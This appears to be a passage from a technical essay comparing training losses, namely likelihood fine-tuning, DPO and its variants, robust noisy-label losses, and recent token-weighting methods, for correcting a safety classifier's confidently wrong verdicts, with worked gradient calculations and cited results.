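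By the chain rule, the gradient of either loss with respect to the model's weights is a number times the gradient of $m$. The two losses therefore change the weights in the same direction on a single example. They differ in how much each example counts relative to the others, and in how that changes during training. The one exception is that cross-entropy also lowers the logits of tokens other than the two labels, which makes little difference if those tokens have almost no probability.

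### The scale and the optimiser

A push of 0.05 looks about twenty times weaker than one of 0.999. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, DPO would indeed be slower. Suppose again that a push of 1 raises the margin by one nat per unit of training, and write $c=-m_{\text{ref}}$ for the size of the initial error. DPO then needs

$$t=\frac{\beta c+e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta^{2}}$$

units to flip it. For the 99.9% error at $\beta=0.1$ this comes to 168 units, compared with 7.9 for cross-entropy.

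But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.05 leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. The fairer comparison therefore sets the initial push to 1 under both losses and looks only at how it fades. For a batch made up entirely of equally wrong verdicts, the times to flip are then:

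| Initial margin | Cross-entropy | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | DPO, $\beta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 (90% wrong) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| −6.9 (99.9% wrong) | 7.9 | 8.4 | 15.0 |
| −13 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 87 |
| −50 | 51 | 762 | over 5 million |

At $\beta=0.1$, a wrong verdict held with 99.9% confidence flips about equally fast under likelihood fine-tuning and DPO. DPO is slower on more confident errors because its gradient weight shrinks as the margin moves away from the reference model's, even while the verdict is still wrong.

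A small $\beta$ does help after the verdict flips. In the comparison that starts at −6.9, going from 50% to 90% confidence in the right verdict takes another 10.2 units with cross-entropy but only 3.6 with DPO. The extra margin might keep the verdict correct on a paraphrase, though it could also make the classifier overconfident elsewhere. A developer can make the gradient fade this slowly without a reference model by dividing the logits by 10 inside the cross-entropy loss, which gives $-\log\sigma(0.1\,m)$.

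In practice, the learning rate often makes a larger difference than the loss. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for both stages of training. Their peak learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ for likelihood fine-tuning and 20 to 40 times lower for preference training, at either $10^{-6}$ or $5\times10^{-7}$. Adam cancels the factor $\beta$ but not the learning rate, so at such settings each preference step changes the model much less than a fine-tuning step does.

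### The offset in a mixed training set

Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so it cannot undo differences in weight between examples. Cross-entropy gives an error made with 99.9% confidence about twenty times the weight of a correct verdict at 95%. Because of the offset $m_{\text{ref}}$, DPO gives both the same weight at the start of training.

That makes outnumbered errors worse. In the earlier example, 10 harmless prompts are outnumbered by 990 similar harmful ones. The total push toward "unsafe" is initially five times the push toward "safe" under cross-entropy, and 99 times under DPO. The majority's push also fades more slowly under DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, the errors' margins would fall by 46 nats before the two sides balanced, compared with about 1.65 nats under cross-entropy.

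The 46 nats follow from a result by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They consider a pair for which a share $\alpha$ of human raters prefer the chosen response. If training minimises the DPO loss perfectly, their Theorem 3.1 gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y^{-}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

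where $y^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. In terms of the margin,

$$m^{*}=m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With $u=\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})$, the average loss is $-\alpha\log\sigma(u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-u)$, which has its minimum where $\sigma(u)=\alpha$. The same calculation applies to prompts that a model cannot tell apart, where $\alpha$ is the share that are harmless.

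For the trigger word "kill", the mixture has one harmless prompt for every nine harmful ones, so $\alpha=0.1$ and the logarithm is −2.2. Dividing by $\beta=0.1$ gives a shift of about −22 nats. DPO would therefore move a harmless prompt from −6.9 to about −29, making the error far more confident, whereas cross-entropy on the same mixture would raise it to −2.2. At $\beta=0.05$, the value that *Know When You're Wrong* used, the shift would be about −44 nats.

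At $\beta=0.1$, DPO flips such a group from a margin of −6.9 only if more than two thirds of the group's prompts are harmless. At $\beta=0.3$, the share must exceed 89%. With cross-entropy, just over half is enough, whatever the starting margin. So when the model lacks features to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, a confident error is harder to correct with a pairwise loss.

However, developers who use DPO to repair a classifier seldom run it on the whole training set. They build pairs from the classifier's errors, which brings $\alpha$ close to 1. The classifier's judgments on those errors then flip, and so do its judgments on harmful prompts with the same features, unless the developer includes enough of those prompts too. Cross-entropy on the same selection would have the same effect. An experiment that first fine-tunes on everything and then applies DPO to selected errors therefore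 changes both the data and the loss.

The offset could still be useful once the developer has balanced the selection. DPO gives substantial weight from the first step to correct verdicts included alongside the errors, while cross-entropy gives little weight to a correct verdict at 99% until other updates have started to lower that probability. DPO might therefore break fewer correct verdicts while it repairs the wrong ones, an advantage that a count of flipped errors alone would not show.

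### A falling loss can leave the ranking wrong

Chen and colleagues also worked out how low the DPO loss has to go before a wrongly ranked pair becomes correct. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the wrong answer, so that $c=-m_{\text{ref}}$. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This follows from the loss formula. At a margin of zero the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, and it decreases as the margin rises.

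Every pair starts at a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. For the 99.9% error, where $c=6.9$, the loss has to fall to 0.41 at $\beta=0.1$, or to 0.12 at $\beta=0.3$, before the model ranks the pair correctly. For $c=50$, it has to fall to 0.007 even at $\beta=0.1$. The average loss can therefore drop a lot while the model still ranks many pairs the wrong way.

Large values of $c$ are common when the outputs are whole responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard set of preference pairs and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. One of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list has $c=457.6$. Its chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on VPN services, and its rejected response is "You're welcome." Each extra token lowers the probability of a response, so length alone can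 make a long answer hundreds of nats less probable than a short one. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, well above the starting value, so the margin had moved in the wrong direction.

A one-token verdict has no such length effect. Its margin reflects how strongly the classifier favours one label, and even the estimated average of −13 for Llama Guard 4's wrong verdicts is small by comparison. This suggests that DPO should flip short verdicts far more easily than the ranking of two long responses.

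To see how often rankings flip in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset, using three random seeds for each model. They followed a random sample of 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but fewer than 10% of the pairs that began with the wrong ranking had flipped by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already correct. Ranking accuracy did not improve much until long after the model had begun to overfit.

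They conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings. The evidence also allows a less pessimistic reading, in which the models ranked pairs poorly because training ended far from the objective's optimum. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, when the model had trained on each pair only once. The researchers also computed how accurately several public chat models would rank pairs at the exact optimum, and for most models this was far higher than their actual accuracy. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for instance, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, but its median accuracy at the optimum, taken over several values of $\beta$, would have been 99%.

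Developers of chat models have a reason to stop training early. In the same experiments, win rate (how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the baseline's) rose with ranking accuracy at first, then fell as the model moved further from its reference. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could rank pairs perfectly and still write poor text. A safety classifier that only outputs a verdict doesn't need to write well, so its developers can train it for longer, provided its verdicts on other inputs don't get worse.

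### Later studies of wrongly ranked pairs

Two studies from 2026 support the finding that DPO leaves many pairs wrongly ranked. Yuan and colleagues describe a mechanism they call "premature satisfaction", in which the weight on a pair shrinks once the model has improved on its reference, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly. In their example, with $\beta=1$, a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1, the weight has already dropped to 0.12.

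Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces negative reference margins with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with the basic form of HyPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, with identical settings and $\beta=0.01$. The DPO model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and the HyPO model ranked 60.4% correctly. With a likelihood term for the chosen response added to DPO, accuracy was 56.3%.

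HyPO's gain shows that the reference margin holds back some corrections, although about 40% of pairs were still wrong afterwards. At such a small $\beta$, a pair whose margin starts 50 nats on the wrong side still has a weight of 0.38 when that margin reaches zero. Many of the remaining errors probably have other causes, such as training for only one epoch at a low learning rate.

On a wrong two-way verdict, HyPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which is cross-entropy with a scale factor, and exactly cross-entropy at $\beta=1$. The change that helped DPO correct more wrong rankings would therefore make it behave more like likelihood fine-tuning on a safety classifier's errors. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model was right and the label was wrong, HyPO pushes harder toward the wrong label than DPO does.

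Yang and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. As $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\,m_{\text{ref}}-m)$, a ranking loss with the reference margin as its target. When the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the target is negative, so the pair can meet it and still be ranked wrongly. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20 to 40% of the data to produce bad references, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. Many pairs' margins rose above their reference values but stalled just below zero.

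They argue that pairs become trapped in this region because the weight vanishes. The weight fades more when the initial error is larger, so this is a serious obstacle for long responses but only a mild one for verdicts. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair of long responses that starts 46.7 nats on the wrong side, one standard deviation in their data, has a weight of 0.009 by the time the gap closes. A verdict that starts 6.9 nats on the wrong side still has a weight of 0.33 at that point.

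Updating the reference model during training also restores the weight. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) does this in stages for models that answer questions about images, because the gradient vanishes as training proceeds if a fixed reference gives the right answer a tiny probability. In the comparison above, resetting the reference once, when the log-odds are halfway to zero, would cut the time to flip a 99.9% error at $\beta=0.3$ from 15.0 to 9.5 units.

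*FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its loss gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly and concentrates on those it already ranks correctly. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, FocalPO still had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four model settings, for example 27.2% against 24.3% on Llama-3-8B. A chat model can evidently improve even when its training gives less weight to the pairs it ranks wrongly. Win rates, which most papers on preference losses report, are therefore weak evidence about whether a loss corrects confident errors.

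### Guards that write a rationale

If a guard writes a rationale before its verdict, a pair does carry information that the correct output alone lacks, because the developer can use the guard's own faulty rationale as the rejected output. DPO then directly lowers the probability of that text, which likelihood fine-tuning does not. The updates from the two losses no longer point in the same direction, so this is where a pairwise loss most plausibly has an advantage of its own.

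With long outputs, the reference margin sums over hundreds of tokens and can start out favoring the wrong output by tens of nats. DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, as the formula in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows, so it can fall even if the correct output becomes less probable.

Sampling both outputs from the guard itself keeps the reference margins smaller. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that on UltraFeedback, a large set of chatbot preferences, the margins varied less and averaged closer to zero when the model being trained had written the responses than when other models had. But on a confident error, the guard almost never produces a correct output to use as the chosen output. If it reaches the right verdict once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 1,000 samples to build a single pair, or has to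 use a rationale from elsewhere.

### Losses without a reference or with a fixed target

Several other pairwise losses, including IPO and SLiC, drop the reference model or set a target for the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC are special cases of one family of losses, each built from a different convex function. The choice of function matters a great deal when the model is confidently wrong.

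SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) removes the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and requires the chosen response to win by a target $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log p(y^{+}\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log p(y^{-}\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

For one-token verdicts this becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\gamma)$, which is cross-entropy with a scale $\beta$ and a positive offset $\gamma$. The gradient stays large until the verdict is correct by some margin.

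ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues proposed after finding that likelihood fine-tuning also raised the probability of rejected responses, adds a pairwise term to cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For longer responses, ORPO averages log-probabilities over tokens before computing the odds. With two verdicts, the odds are $e^{m}$ for the correct one and $e^{-m}$ for the wrong one, so the added term is $-\lambda\log\sigma(2m)$. Its gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient and strengthens it.

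SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge, $\max(0,\,\delta-m)$, plus a likelihood term. The hinge's gradient with respect to the margin is constant until the margin reaches $\delta$, then zero. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes the likelihood term as raising the probability of the chosen response, while *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as raising the probability of the reference model's own answer. On a confident error, the reference model's answer is usually the wrong verdict, so under *RainbowPO*'s description the likelihood term works against the correction, though the hinge still outweighs it as long as the term's coefficient is below 1.

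*Cal-DPO* (2024) gives another version of the hinge, $\max(0,\,1-\beta[m-m_{\text{ref}}])$, which measures the margin relative to the reference model's. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss reaches zero once the margin has improved by 10 nats. A margin that starts at −6.9 therefore ends at 3.1, which corrects the error, but one that starts at −13 ends at −3 and the judgment stays wrong.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses a squared loss:

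$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-m_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the target margin exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats above the reference margin. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference margin is below $-1/(2\tau)$, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. With $\tau=0.1$, training moves the margin for the 99.9% error from −6.9 to −1.9 and stops there, leaving the model 87% confident in the wrong verdict. To correct the verdict, the developer would need to set $\tau$ below about 0.072.

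The table compares the push on a verdict that starts at −6.9. The constants are illustrative. An optimiser such as Adam removes differences in overall scale, so the change from one column to the next matters more than the size of the numbers.

| Loss and constants | Push at −6.9 | Push at 0 | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.5 | Fades above 0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.033 | Fades over tens of nats |
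| HyPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.067 | 0.05 | Fades over tens of nats |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 2.0 | 1.46 | Fades above 0.5 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | Fades above 0 |
| SLiC hinge, $\delta=1$ | 1 | 1 | At 1 |
| Hinge relative to reference, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | At 3.1 |
| IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 10 | −3.8 | At −1.9 |

IPO has the largest initial push but is the only loss in the table that would leave this error uncorrected. Its push is negative at zero, so it would pull an already corrected verdict back toward the wrong label. SimPO and the SLiC hinge keep most or all of their push until the verdict flips and require a positive margin, so they suit confident errors better than DPO does. Because there are only two labels, a developer could apply either loss to an ordinary labelled dataset, without preference pairs or a reference model.

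## Evidence from research on noisy labels and robust losses

The losses compared so far all treat the label as correct. But some labels are wrong, and a wrong label on an easy prompt produces the same numbers in training as a right label on a confident error, so the loss can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose a classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 99.9% on two prompts that the dataset labels safe. One asks how to kill a mosquito, and the classifier is wrong. The other asks how to poison a neighbour, and an annotator clicked the wrong button. For both prompts, the label has a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the push toward "safe" is 0.999.

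Research on noisy labels has mostly focused on protecting models from mistakes like the annotator's, usually by reducing the influence of examples on which the model strongly disagrees with the label. These methods are designed to make the gradient vanish on confident errors, so they also preserve the classifier's mistake about the mosquito.

### Losses that shrink the push

From here on, $p$ stands for the probability that the classifier gives to the dataset's label, whether or not that label is right. Mean absolute error (MAE) is then $2-2p$. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this loss is robust to label noise and that cross-entropy is sensitive to it. The proof relies on symmetry: the values of the loss over all possible labels must add up to a constant $C$. Suppose that annotators flip a share $\eta$ of safety labels at random. The expected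 loss on a prompt whose true label is $y$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,L(y)+\eta\,[C-L(y)]=(1-2\eta)\,L(y)+\eta C$$

Suppose a binary label is flipped with probability $\eta$, whatever the input or true label. If a loss's values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, and $\eta$ is below one half, the model that minimises the expected loss on the noisy labels also minimises it on clean labels. Mean absolute error (MAE) meets this condition because $(2-2p)+2p=2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to one of the labels. Cross-entropy doesn't, because $-\log p-\log(1-p)$ changes with $p$ and has no upper limit.

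The price is a small gradient on confident errors. Leaving out the constant factor of 2, MAE's push on the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 at $p=0.001$. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_q}{\partial m}=p^{q}(1-p)$$

At $q=1$ this loss is MAE without the factor of 2, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes cross-entropy. With $q=0.7$, the push at $p=0.001$ is 0.008. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated version that is flat wherever $p$ is below a threshold $k$, which they set to 0.5, so those examples have no gradient. With only two verdicts, that threshold removes every example the model gets wrong from training.

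Normalisation is another way to make a loss symmetric. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes a version of cross-entropy that divides the loss on the given label by the sum of the losses on all labels. With two possible verdicts, when the model assigns the given label a probability of $p=0.001$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logit has a magnitude of about 0.0002.

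Focal loss has the opposite effect. Its formula, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, quote for contrast with their own method, is $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$. The factor in front takes weight away from examples that the model already gets right. For two verdicts, the push on the margin works out as

$$(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\big[(1-p)-\gamma\,p\log p\big]$$

With $\gamma=2$ this is 1.01 on the 99.9% error, much the same as under cross-entropy, but only 0.0004 on a correct verdict at 95%.

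The last column of the table uses the earlier example of 10 confident errors and 990 similar harmful prompts with correct verdicts. For each loss, it compares the total push from the errors at the first step with that from the correct verdicts.

| Loss | Push on the 99.9% error | Push on a correct verdict at 95% | Balance at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 1.01 | 0.0004 | 28 to 1 for the errors |
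| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.05 | 5 to 1 against |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $q=0.7$ | 0.008 | 0.048 | 600 to 1 against |
| Mean absolute error | 0.001 | 0.048 | 4,700 to 1 against |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 0.0002 | 0.021 | 13,000 to 1 against |
| Truncated version, $q=0.7$, $k=0.5$ | 0 | 0.048 | The errors have no effect |

The ratios matter more than the absolute sizes because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch. If a developer trained only on confident errors with MAE, Adam would enlarge the tiny gradients and the errors could still flip. In a mixed batch, ordinary examples largely determine the rescaling. With plain gradient descent, training on the 99.9% error alone would take about 1,010 units to flip it under MAE, 184 under generalized cross-entropy, and 7.9 under cross-entropy.

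Robust losses also change where training ends when a model can't tell the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. In the earlier group of prompts containing "kill", one in ten was harmless, and cross-entropy settled at a margin of −2.2 on the harmless ones. Generalized cross-entropy settles where

$$m^{*}=\frac{1}{1-q}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

and $\alpha$ is again the harmless share. At $q=0.7$ that gives −7.3, so an error that started at 99.9% would end slightly worse. Under MAE there is no balance point, and the margin keeps falling. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ stops at about −0.8, which reduces the classifier's confidence in "unsafe" to 69% but leaves the verdict wrong. No choice among these losses makes up for missing features.

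### Robustness without a vanishing gradient

A symmetric loss need not have a small gradient on confident errors. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the unhinged loss is the only multi-class loss that is both symmetric and convex. With two verdicts, symmetry means that $L(-m)=C-L(m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $C$ is a constant. If $L$ is also convex, the left side is convex and the right side is concave, so $L$ must be a straight line. Its gradient with respect to the margin is therefore the same on confident errors as everywhere else.

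DPO's loss is also nearly linear at first. While the margin is close to the reference margin, the loss is approximately $\log 2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(m-m_{\text{ref}})$, so DPO gives all pairs about equal weight and acts like a noise-robust loss. This protects the model from a few wrong labels, because the many right ones outweigh them, but the majority also outweighs correct labels on unusual prompts.

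### What suppression costs in accuracy

Zhang and Sabuncu compared MAE with cross-entropy on clean labels by training ResNet, a standard image network, with Adam on two sets of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, MAE took much longer to converge and ended less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, MAE reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after 7. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* had already noted that training with MAE is slow because its gradient saturates.

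A new network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so MAE starts with weak gradients on the whole dataset. A guard model that already gets most verdicts right would be affected less overall. Its confident errors could still receive almost no training because their average weight is tiny, and its accuracy could look normal because those errors are few.

Researchers often add cross-entropy back to robust losses to restore learning. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* lists several such mixtures, including symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted average of cross-entropy and MAE. With equal weights, its gradient with respect to the logit is about 0.5 when the model is 99.9% confident in the wrong answer. That is enough to correct the error, but a mislabelled prompt also regains half of the influence it had under cross-entropy.

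### Clipping

Many training set-ups clip the gradient, shrinking its norm to a threshold whenever it exceeds that threshold. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch keeps its direction, so each example retains its share of the update. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a 2020 result by Menon and colleagues that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to label noise. By the same reasoning, ordinary clipping is unlikely to cause a stall, because it can slow training as a whole but doesn't specifically weaken the updates from confident errors.

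Menon and colleagues proposed a different kind of clipping, the partially Huberised loss, which limits the slope of the loss with respect to $p$. Cross-entropy has a slope of $1/p$ in magnitude, or 1,000 on the 99.9% error. A limit of 10 reduces the gradient with respect to the logit from 0.999 to about 0.01. This version does protect against wrong labels, but it also suppresses corrections when the label is right and the model is confidently wrong.

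The 2022 paper's own method, LogitClip, limits the norm of the logit vector. With two verdict logits and a limit of 1, the margin between them can't exceed about 1.4, so the classifier is never more than about 80% confident. The count of near-certain errors then falls to zero, although just as many verdicts may be wrong.

### Memorisation and selection by loss

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* describes a 2017 experiment in which large networks of several architectures learned completely random labels on CIFAR-10 and the much larger image dataset ImageNet. This counts against the claim that confident errors resist likelihood fine-tuning, because a network that can memorise a random label can presumably also memorise a correct one that contradicts its current judgment, if training lasts long enough.

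Networks tend to fit labels that follow the common pattern first and exceptions later, as in Ren's simulation. Research on noisy labels calls these phases early learning and memorisation, and a common defence is to stop training before memorisation begins. Early stopping helps when the exceptions are mistakes, but if they are corrections of confident errors, it ends training just before the verdicts would have flipped.

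Another defence, used in Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss, keeps only the examples with small losses. Minimising this loss is equivalent to alternating between updating the examples' weights, which are 1 if $p$ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and training the network with those weights. They call the weight update pruning and caution against it at the start of training, when the network's probabilities are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

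A fine-tuned guard is past that stage, but its probabilities are still a poor guide to which labels are correct on prompts it confidently misjudges. If the guard gives a wrong verdict 99.9% probability, the label that corrects it has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.05 for a label that matches a correct verdict at 95%. A method that drops high-loss examples will therefore discard the correction among the first. Cleaning a dataset by dropping labels that the current classifier rates as improbable also removes these corrections, and because this happens before fine-tuning starts, no choice of loss can recover them.

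### Fine-tuning methods with the same trade

Since 2025, several methods for fine-tuning language models have reintroduced small gradients on improbable labels. They were designed mostly to improve reasoning or reduce forgetting, but they also suppress the gradient on such labels when used to train a safety classifier.

Wu and colleagues developed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by comparing likelihood fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own outputs and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as a reinforcement gradient with a weight of $1/p$ on the reference output, and argue that this weight makes the gradient excessively large when $p$ is small. This overstates the problem, because in their formula the model samples the reference output with probability $p$, which cancels the weight, and the gradient on the logits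 never exceeds 1. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which is treated as a constant when taking the derivative. The resulting gradient on the token's logit has size $p(1-p)$, the same as under MAE.

DFT works very well on mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. On olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT's weighting is the reverse of focal loss, which Wu and colleagues justify by saying that overfitting and memorisation have replaced underfitting as the main difficulty. But for a classifier with a few persistent errors, the difficulty is still underfitting on those errors.

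Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) targets cases where a model confidently disagrees with its training text. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why fine-tuning on a new domain damages a model's general abilities. They compared ordinary training text with text that the model had written itself. The ordinary text contained many "confident conflicts", tokens to which the model gave a low probability while being nearly certain of another token. A model that gives 99.9% probability to the wrong safety verdict has such a conflict with a correct training label. When they left out the tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's prediction is), most of the damage disappeared.

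EAFT multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, computed over the 20 most likely tokens and divided by its maximum, $\ln 20$. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 mathematics solutions from a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered the average on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5. With EAFT, the mathematics average was 69.3 and the general average was 80.1. In medicine and the use of software tools, EAFT again roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task and caused less forgetting.

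Diao and colleagues also tracked the loss on low-entropy tokens, the group that contains the conflicts. Ordinary fine-tuning drove this loss toward zero, while under EAFT it stayed about level. A token that the model still gets wrong has a probability below one half and so a loss of at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore mean that at most about a tenth of the tokens were still wrong. Diao and colleagues did not count how many predictions flipped, and they trained for 10 epochs, longer than many developers do. Still, this is direct evidence that likelihood fine-tuning corrects confident disagreements on its training data when it runs long enough.

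They also tried removing the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The mathematics score fell to 65.6, compared with 69.3 under EAFT. Tokens that a model already predicts correctly and with near certainty have almost no gradient, so removing them should hardly matter. The drop probably came from removing the conflicts, which would mean that some of them carried information the model needed.

EAFT assumes that a model's confident predictions are worth keeping. Diao and colleagues write that it would therefore protect a model's confident errors, and they recommend against using it to correct outdated facts. The damage that EAFT prevents also matters less for a classifier that only outputs verdicts. Such a model doesn't need to stay good at following instructions or answering exam questions, as long as its verdicts on other prompts stay correct.

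Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, put many of these methods into one formula. The push on the logit of the target token is a gate multiplied by the error:

$$p^{\alpha}\times(1-p)$$

Cross-entropy has $\alpha=0$, MAE and DFT have $\alpha=1$, and generalized cross-entropy lies in between. Wang and colleagues let $\alpha$ vary from token to token. Their main method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), sets it to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is near 1 whenever the model is confident of anything. A second method, named after the Cayley transform that they used to derive it, computes $\alpha$ from the probability of the target alone:

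$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

The following values apply the methods to a two-way verdict, with the gate held constant in the derivative:

| Method | Push on the 99.9% error | Push on a correct verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| DFT | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| EAFT | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| DEFT | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Cayley variant | 0.997 | 0.048 |

EAFT also shrinks the gradient on most correct verdicts, so in a mixed batch it reduces the relative influence of a confident error much less than DFT does. The two methods by Wang and colleagues differ most, with the Cayley variant producing a gradient on the error almost a thousand times as large as DEFT's, which is close to zero.

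This difference hardly shows in their benchmark averages. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11.4% with DEFT and 10.4% with the Cayley variant after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 52.0% and 51.5% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a loss to correct confident errors.

Wang and colleagues found that the best gate depends on the model's prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.1% on mathematics after training with the linear loss ($\alpha=1$), compared with 16.8% after cross-entropy. On medical questions the two losses were about equal. The linear loss did worse on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, which had barely appeared in the models' earlier training. It reduced the similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the right ones from 30.2 to 14.3, while cross-entropy raised it to 33.4. A confident safety error fits none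 of these settings, because the model's predictions are confident, as in mathematics, but wrong on the prompt in question.

These methods offer one explanation for reports that fine-tuning does not correct confident errors. If a developer's training recipe includes DFT, DEFT or a filter on high losses, fine-tuning leaves such errors in place. Switching to DPO would restore the training pressure to correct them, but so would switching back to plain cross-entropy.

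### How often the label is the mistake

Suppressing disagreement makes sense if most disagreements come from wrong labels. In safety data, wrong or disputed labels are common. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public training set for safety classifiers, without seeing the original labels. The researchers then trained classifiers on the resulting dataset, AIMS, whose labels match the originals on 72% of prompts. Another 15.2% are labeled safe in WildGuardMix but harmful in AIMS, and 12.3% are the reverse.

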